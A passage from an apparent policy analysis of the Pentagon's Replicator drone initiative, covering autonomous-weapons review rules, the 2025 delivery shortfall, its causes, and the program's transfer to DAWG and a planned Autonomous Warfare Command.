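NSPM-11 reopened the question of whether rules written for individual weapons can handle large groups of them. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the order requires yearly reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the chain of command and operational authorities. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona feared that a hurried rewrite of the directive would weaken the safeguards, and asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*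 describes the directive, until then fairly obscure, as the centre of a Washington debate over guardrails for military AI.

Whether a Replicator swarm needs senior review depends partly on what officials count as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. In a Replicator swarm, those steps could be spread over an unarmed scout, shared software from another company and a Switchblade munition. If officials classify the parts separately, the scout is exempt because it is unarmed, the software may not count as a weapon, and the munition is semi-autonomous. All three could avoid senior review even if together they find and attack targets without an operator.

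The existing directive may already cover a group of connected drones, although CSIS concludes that its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon needs to change. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the equipment a weapon needs to work, and it requires review when someone modifies an ordinary weapon to make it autonomous. Officials could read both provisions to cover the group, but they could also read them more narrowly, and a military service facing a deadline would have a reason to do so.

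Just Security argues that the directive's definitions should be tighter, because they may not handle different kinds of target groups or new uses of AI, but that the directive doesn't need a wholesale overhaul. This position seems right for the reassignment case, where the directive specifies who must choose the targets but not how long that choice remains valid.

The number of munitions in an attack does not by itself change their classification. A thousand munitions attacking a thousand targets that operators selected can be semi-autonomous, while one munition that searches for any tank to attack is autonomous. But errors have greater consequences in a larger attack. If each munition has a 0.5 percent chance of hitting something the operator did not intend, four munitions produce 0.02 such strikes on average and a thousand produce five. Munitions running the same software may also make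 the same mistake at once, such as misidentifying the same model of ferry.

The directive allows for this in principle, because it requires reviewers to match the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended attack. They should therefore demand a lower error rate for a thousand munitions than for four. The directive sets no figure, which is understandable because its rules cover everything from a ship's gun to a swarm, so reviewers must decide how much lower the rate should be.

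Testers cannot try every situation. If each munition can be searching, assigned to a target, attacking or lost, ten munitions have 4¹⁰ possible combinations of states, or more than a million, and a hundred have 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. Many of these combinations are practically identical, so testers can use simulations to look for dangerous patterns and then try the worst of them with real vehicles. But the small live tests made public for Replicator's software provide little evidence of how a group of hundreds would behave.

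Software updates make this a continuing problem. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures make it substantially different. A minor correction to a map display presumably doesn't qualify, but a new method of dividing targets among munitions might. If three senior officials had to sign off on every update, engineers could not keep up with an enemy who changes jamming tactics every week. But without any new reviews, a series of changes that each seemed small could make a swarm very different from the version the officials approved.

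A yearly review of the directive cannot keep up with the software, which will change many times between reviews. A more practical rule would let reviewers set limits in advance, such as the types of target, the area and the largest group of drones that testers have covered. Engineers could then update the software within those limits as long as it passed the safety tests again, but would need a new senior review to go beyond them.

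## What was delivered by August 2025 and who took it over

On 28 August 2025, two years to the day after Hicks announced Replicator, Sarah Pearson, DIU's director of commercial engagement, told reporters at the same annual conference, "We were able to field hundreds, not multiple 1,000s," according to Aviation Today. Hicks's promise required at least 2,000, so three days before the deadline the department had apparently fielded fewer than half that number.

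Nobody has published an exact count of what was delivered. The target is secret, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that even some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts did not know it.

### Where the figure of "hundreds" comes from

T.S. Allen ran Replicator 1 at DIU until about June. A week before Pearson spoke, Allen told a seminar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that DIU had delivered "hundreds of drones to warfighters". He said thousands more were on contract and that companies were still building them when he left.

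Later accounts rely heavily on Allen's description of how things stood in June, so they add little independent confirmation. The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that the department had fielded "only hundreds" by the summer of 2025, and attributed this to one former defence official. It links the sentence to the Brookings seminar, so the official is almost certainly Allen. The Washington Times quoted an earlier edition of the same briefing.

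Pearson's figure is better evidence of what had been delivered by the deadline, because she still worked at DIU and spoke at the end of August. But it isn't entirely clear what she was counting. She had been discussing AeroVironment's Switchblade munitions, and Aviation Today treats "hundreds" as the first official figure for Switchblades delivered under Replicator. If she meant only those, other drones would raise the total. But "multiple 1,000s" matches the wording of the whole program's goal, which suggests she was counting everything in it. She also said she was "sticking with hundreds", as if that were the figure she was free to give. Neither she nor Allen said whether the figure included the classified systems.

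Other officials sounded more hopeful without giving a different number. In written testimony to the Senate in June 2025, which Hicks and Sherman quote, Hegseth said Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems", with thousands more planned in the next budget. His description of Replicator 1's progress could be true even if the program had delivered only a few hundred drones and ordered the rest.

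*Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Hicks said in January that Replicator was on track, and that Allen said it was still on track when he left. For that to be true, deliveries would have had to surge very late. If "hundreds" means at most 999, the military received no more than about 77 drones a month on average in the 13 months after the first deliveries in May 2024. To reach 2,000 by the end of August, it needed at least 500 a month in July and August, more than six times as many. The schedule may have looked like this, since factories do speed up as an order proceeds, but Pearson's remark suggests that the surge didn't come in time.

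Hicks and Sherman wrote in June 2026 that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by the deadline, and that the department may have reached the goal since then. Both left the Pentagon in January 2025 and had only public information about what followed.

### From a contract to a trained unit

Much of the disagreement over whether Replicator succeeded comes from counting drones at different stages:

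| Stage | What has happened | What officials have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Hicks has approved the product | Four products by name, plus boats, an Air Force prototype and classified systems |
| Contracted | The government has ordered it | "Thousands more" by about June 2025 |
| Produced | The company has finished building it | No figure |
| Delivered | The military has received it | "Hundreds" by August 2025 |
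| Usable | A trained unit has it, with controls and spare parts | Some units trained by August 2024, but no figure |

Suppose the department had ordered 3,000 drones by June 2025 and received 800 by the end of August. Its orders would have exceeded 2,000, but its deliveries would have fallen 1,200 short of that number. Allen told the seminar that he counted hundreds delivered and thousands on contract as a win and "sort of, mission accomplished".

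Hicks's test was stricter because it required the department to field the drones in time, so drones still in production did not count. Based on the public figures, Replicator 1 fell short of that test.

Pearson gave a different reason for calling it a success. "We consider the problem set to have been met," she said, describing Replicator as a prototype effort that DIU was now handing over. DIU usually shows that a commercial product can do a military job, and a service then buys it in quantity. A few hundred drones may be enough to show that. But Hicks had launched Replicator to get the Pentagon from prototypes to mass production, where it kept getting stuck, and if DIU stopped at the prototype, it stopped before the work Replicator was meant to do.

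The public knows least about the last stage in the table, which is the one that matters most in a war. Hicks said in August 2024 that the first units had finished training on their new equipment. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* shows soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division firing the Switchblade 600 in training in Hawaii. Allen stressed that the hundreds had gone to the joint force and not just "to some exercise in Indiana", which is some evidence that units could use them. But Haley and colleagues had found that the services were late to arrange training and maintenance. Training also uses up loitering munitions, and a Switchblade fired at a practice target still counts as delivered.

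### Later deliveries, and drones that don't count

If the companies completed the orders Allen described, the military has since received thousands of Replicator drones. The program would then have been late, a less serious failure than never delivering them. The department does not appear to have published a count since August 2025, so the public can't tell whether the companies completed the orders.

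The most encouraging later report came from Admiral Paparo, who said of Replicator in December 2025, "It's alive," according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’: Biden-era Replicator drone initiative lives on as DAWG*. His forces were running simulations and live exercises with it, though in secure places outside the western Pacific, where they could learn most. This shows that some equipment existed and that troops were practising with it, but not how much there was or whether any was stored close enough to Taiwan to matter.

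American forces also fired hundreds of one-way attack drones at Iran in early 2026. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing of 5 March, Senator Wicker named one type, LUCAS, which American engineers had copied from Iran's Shahed-136. LUCAS isn't on the public list of Replicator systems. It could be connected to the initiative, because Tranche 1.2 included classified long-range strike weapons, but no official has linked the two.

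Readers could easily confuse Replicator's numbers with the much larger ones for Drone Dominance, the push for small drones that Hegseth ordered in July 2025. Its program manager, Travis Metz, told the same hearing that the winners of the first competition would get orders to deliver 30,000 small attack drones over five months. He planned to buy another 50,000 or 60,000 in a second round that August. Wicker expected 300,000 by 2027.

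None of these belong in Replicator's total. Drone Dominance has its own managers and funding, and it placed its first orders six months after Replicator's deadline. It also buys a much smaller weapon. If $1.1 billion paid for all 300,000 drones, each would cost about $3,700, so the price of one $170,000 Switchblade would buy roughly 46 of them. The Pentagon was buying cheap attack drones by the tens of thousands in 2026, but those orders don't show what Replicator delivered in 2025. Metz's figures were also for orders and plans rather than deliveries.

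### Why so few arrived in time

If thousands of drones were on contract by June 2025, as Allen's statement suggests, the department had by then found products it wanted at prices it would pay. It lacked time, either because it had ordered late or because the companies built slowly.

Funding delays are a good explanation for the late orders. Congress passed the 2024 budget almost six months late and never passed a regular defence budget for 2025. The $500 million in the law of July 2025 probably came too late to change the number delivered by August. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the department had committed only half of the money from that law almost a year after it passed. That money covers far more than drones, but if the department was that slow overall, it is unlikely to have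 turned Replicator's share into finished weapons in eight weeks.

Production also appears to have been slow. AeroVironment made the Switchblade 600, the only weapon the department had named in the first tranche. In June 2024 the Army planned to buy more than a thousand of them over the following year, but the company had delivered only hundreds by late August 2025. The program was behind even on its most mature publicly named product. Hicks and Sherman point out that AeroVironment told investors in March 2025 that high winds and wildfires in southern California had shut down its manufacturing and disrupted its supplies, but the fires can't explain delays at companies elsewhere.

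Some of those companies may not have been ready. By November 2024 the department had considered more than 500 companies for Replicator and made awards to more than 30, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defence industry. Industry sources told The Washington Times that DIU had favoured newcomers, some of which had only prototypes. Other sources blamed the acquisition system, which they thought could hardly field a drone within two years of a contract, whatever DIU did. Pearson, however, said companies could increase production once the department told them exactly how many drones it wanted. Her view and the sources' criticisms could both be correct if the department told companies too late.

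Price explains less than it first appears to, because Replicator's two-year budget of $1 billion could cover 2,000 drones. At $170,000 each, 2,000 Switchblades would cost $340 million, about a third of that budget. A mix of 1,800 Switchblades and 200 boats at $2 million each would cost about $706 million, before software or any classified weapons. That fits within the two-year budget but exceeds the first year's $500 million, so high prices made the program more vulnerable to late funding.

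Problems with the shared software explain even less of the shortfall. Hicks's goal didn't require the drones to work together, and one soldier with a tablet can fire a Switchblade without swarm software. Software faults may well have delayed the boats, since the military kept changing their programs, but boats were probably a small part of the planned total.

Several former officials blamed the change of administration. One told The Washington Times that the new leaders saw Replicator as a Biden-era project and "an extremely low priority". Another said the services cut back their purchases during the transition, so DIU had to buy drones itself to compensate. The second claim is more specific, and such cuts would have directly affected the count. But most drones ordered in the spring of 2025 would have arrived after August, unless companies had already nearly finished them. Hegseth was also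 praising the program by June. The officials who blame his team had worked on Replicator themselves, and they would bear less responsibility for a shortfall that began after January.

The explanation that best fits the public evidence is late orders combined with slow production. Hicks's departure probably added to the delays, but nobody has published the delivery schedule that would show whether the program was already behind when she left.

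### Whether the number was the point

Replicator's defenders say critics focus too much on the number of drones. Hicks and Sherman write that the initiative "was never just about buying drones". The defenders argue that its main aim was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, and that it succeeded.

Before Replicator missed its target, Hicks had said in September 2023 that she wanted to replicate a process as well as a product, and in March 2024 that she hoped the first $1 billion would lead the services to invest much more in autonomy themselves. The services and Congress have since spent more. Hicks and Sherman estimate from their own reading of the July 2025 law that it put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems in Replicator 1.

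In November 2025 Hegseth also announced in a speech that he was abolishing the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Joint Staff's slow process for approving requirements. He planned to replace it with three decision forums and a fund for buying promising products immediately. Doug Beck, who had resigned as DIU's director in August, welcomed the speech as taking the transformation "to the next level".

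It is much harder to show that Replicator caused any of this. The war in Ukraine had convinced many people that the United States needed cheap drones, and people had complained about the requirements process for decades. Hegseth might have made the same changes even if Hicks had never given her speech. He also abolished the two committees through which she had run Replicator, so he did not keep her method.

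Replicator 2 was the first attempt to repeat the process, so it provides a rough check on it. Hicks and Grady consulted the services and regional commands about several possible problems to address, and Austin chose defence against small drones. He had commanded troops in Iraq when roadside bombs were killing and maiming them, and he saw cheap drones as a similar threat. In a September 2024 memorandum, he gave priority to protecting the most critical bases and concentrations of troops.

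The Pentagon announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after announcing Replicator 2 itself. Replicator 1 had taken about nine months from announcement to first delivery, and the process was supposed to get easier with repetition. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Replicator 2 went through a change of administration and a change of management, and the department may have made earlier purchases in secret.

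### Who took over

In 2025, the Pentagon transferred Replicator's ready-to-use drones to the military services, Replicator 2 to a new task force, and the rest of the initiative to DAWG.

Pearson said the first drones would go to one service, which she did not name. It was most likely the Army, since it was buying the Switchblades. A defence official then told DefenseScoop by email that the administration was moving "proven Replicator capabilities" to the people who would use them, but declined to discuss cost or progress. It is unclear from the word "proven" what happened to the systems that had not worked well.

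In late August 2025 Hegseth gave Replicator 2's resources to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a new organisation for defending against small drones, and told it to work with DIU on spending the money. The transfer was sensible because several parts of the department had been working on the problem separately.

The transfer to DAWG, a new division of Special Operations Command, the headquarters for units such as the Navy SEALs, caused more argument. Some insiders told The Washington Times that Replicator was meant to help every service buy faster, and that some services might lose access once a single command controlled it. Supporters replied that special operations forces had long been good at developing new equipment, and that DIU had always planned to hand off the program. Paparo, Replicator's main customer, did not seem worried and said that only the name had changed.

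Its contents changed too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at the same event in December 2025 that DAWG was working with Paparo on larger one-way attack drones, while Drone Dominance handled the small ones. Wicker later added small uncrewed boats to DAWG's responsibilities. The larger drones are a reasonable answer to the old objection about range, because they might be able to cross the Taiwan Strait, which a Switchblade can't do. But they usually cost more, so DAWG would need much more money to buy them by the thousand.

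### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Replicator 1 had a planned budget of about $1 billion over two years.

Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion request was in the regular defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the department had put DAWG's funding there because officials have more flexibility over when to commit reconciliation money, which suits a one-time increase and fast-changing technology. General Steven Whitney, who oversaw resources for the Joint Staff, said most of the money would pay for developing new capabilities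 in steps, rather than for buying one design in bulk. The number of drones therefore could not be estimated directly from the total.

Congress was unenthusiastic, and none of its spending bills relied on the reconciliation money. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed DAWG first among the biggest losers. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for DAWG, the full amount in the regular request, and $1.4 billion for Task Force 401. If that division survives, Task Force 401, which shoots down small drones, will get more than DAWG, which inherited Replicator 1.

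Senate appropriators objected to relying on reconciliation money. They argued that a single large payment doesn't give companies the confidence to invest in factories that steady annual budgets do. They also pointed out that when Congress fails to pass a budget and extends the previous year's spending, the extension doesn't renew reconciliation money. Replicator had already suffered from both problems. The committee did add money above the request for a long list of priorities, including drones, shipbuilding, munitions and missile defence.

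*Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Michael said in June the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if the reconciliation bill failed. Such cuts would test the department's priorities, because each of those weapons has the support of a military service and a group of lawmakers. Hicks had avoided this conflict by promising not to take money from long-range missiles.

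By late November the bill appeared to have failed. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass one, as Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons*. Congress still had not settled the regular budget for 2027. DAWG was therefore most likely to get about $1 billion, more than four times what it got in 2026 but less than 2 percent of the request. It also had some money from the 2025 reconciliation law, so the annual figures may understate what it could spend.

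### One or two systems instead of eight

In September 2026 Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, had already told the conference where Hicks had announced Replicator that he did not know whether DAWG would get the full amount. He feared that DAWG would lose momentum without at least some of the money. An enemy could attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone, he said, which left the United States "on the losing end of that cost imposition curve". Hicks had used the same reasoning three years earlier to argue that America could put China in that position.

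Marks would not describe DAWG's systems, all of which he said were classified, but he did discuss problems with drones already in use. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, he had recently visited a special forces unit in Alabama that was using six to eight different systems in one exercise, each requiring different skills. He wanted to choose one or two and use them throughout the force, with common standards, control interfaces and training.

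DIU had tried to solve this problem with ACT. Marks's solution is instead to choose fewer products, which reduces the work before any software is involved. With three control programs, cutting eight types of drone to two reduces the adapters needed from 24 to six. Soldiers also learn two sets of controls instead of eight, and a unit can carry fewer kinds of spare parts.

Standardising on one or two drone designs makes a force easier to defeat. If an enemy learns to jam one of two equally common types, half the drones may become useless, compared with an eighth if there are eight types. Standardising also strengthens the winning companies' position and makes it harder to replace a design every year or two, which Replicator's planners had wanted to do. A common interface would keep more variety, since companies could compete to build different drones that accept the same commands. Marks asked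 for both standard vehicles and a common interface. The interface seems the better place to start, but it wouldn't be ready in time for a sergeant who has to train people next month.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a much larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. That phrase usually means a command can buy its own equipment and train its own people, as Special Operations Command does. A four-star officer would lead the new command, which the department aimed to establish by 1 October 2027.

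Until then, a team called Project Agincourt would test the new arrangements. Hegseth put Owen West and Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser in charge. West, who had advised on Drone Dominance before becoming director of DIU, would handle money, risk and expansion, while Strasiser would concentrate on how troops use the machines in combat. Each service would also create job categories for specialists in autonomous systems, so that they could make a career in the field.

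A command with its own budget could order drones without persuading the Army or Navy to pay for them, and the people buying the drones could work beside those who will fight with them. Hegseth described this as fusing procurement with operations. Hicks had rejected this kind of arrangement for Replicator and left buying to the services, so the program depended on them. They had their own priorities and, by some accounts, disliked DIU.

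But a separate command could also give the other services less reason to change. If the Navy can treat autonomous boats as another command's job, it may keep planning its fleet without them. The career paths inside each service might reduce that risk, as long as the services promote the people who follow them.

Hegseth also needs Congress to pass legislation for the new command. The Senate Armed Services Committee had included in its 2027 defence bill a provision to permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", which suggests some support for the idea under a different name. Congress had not passed the bill when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in September.
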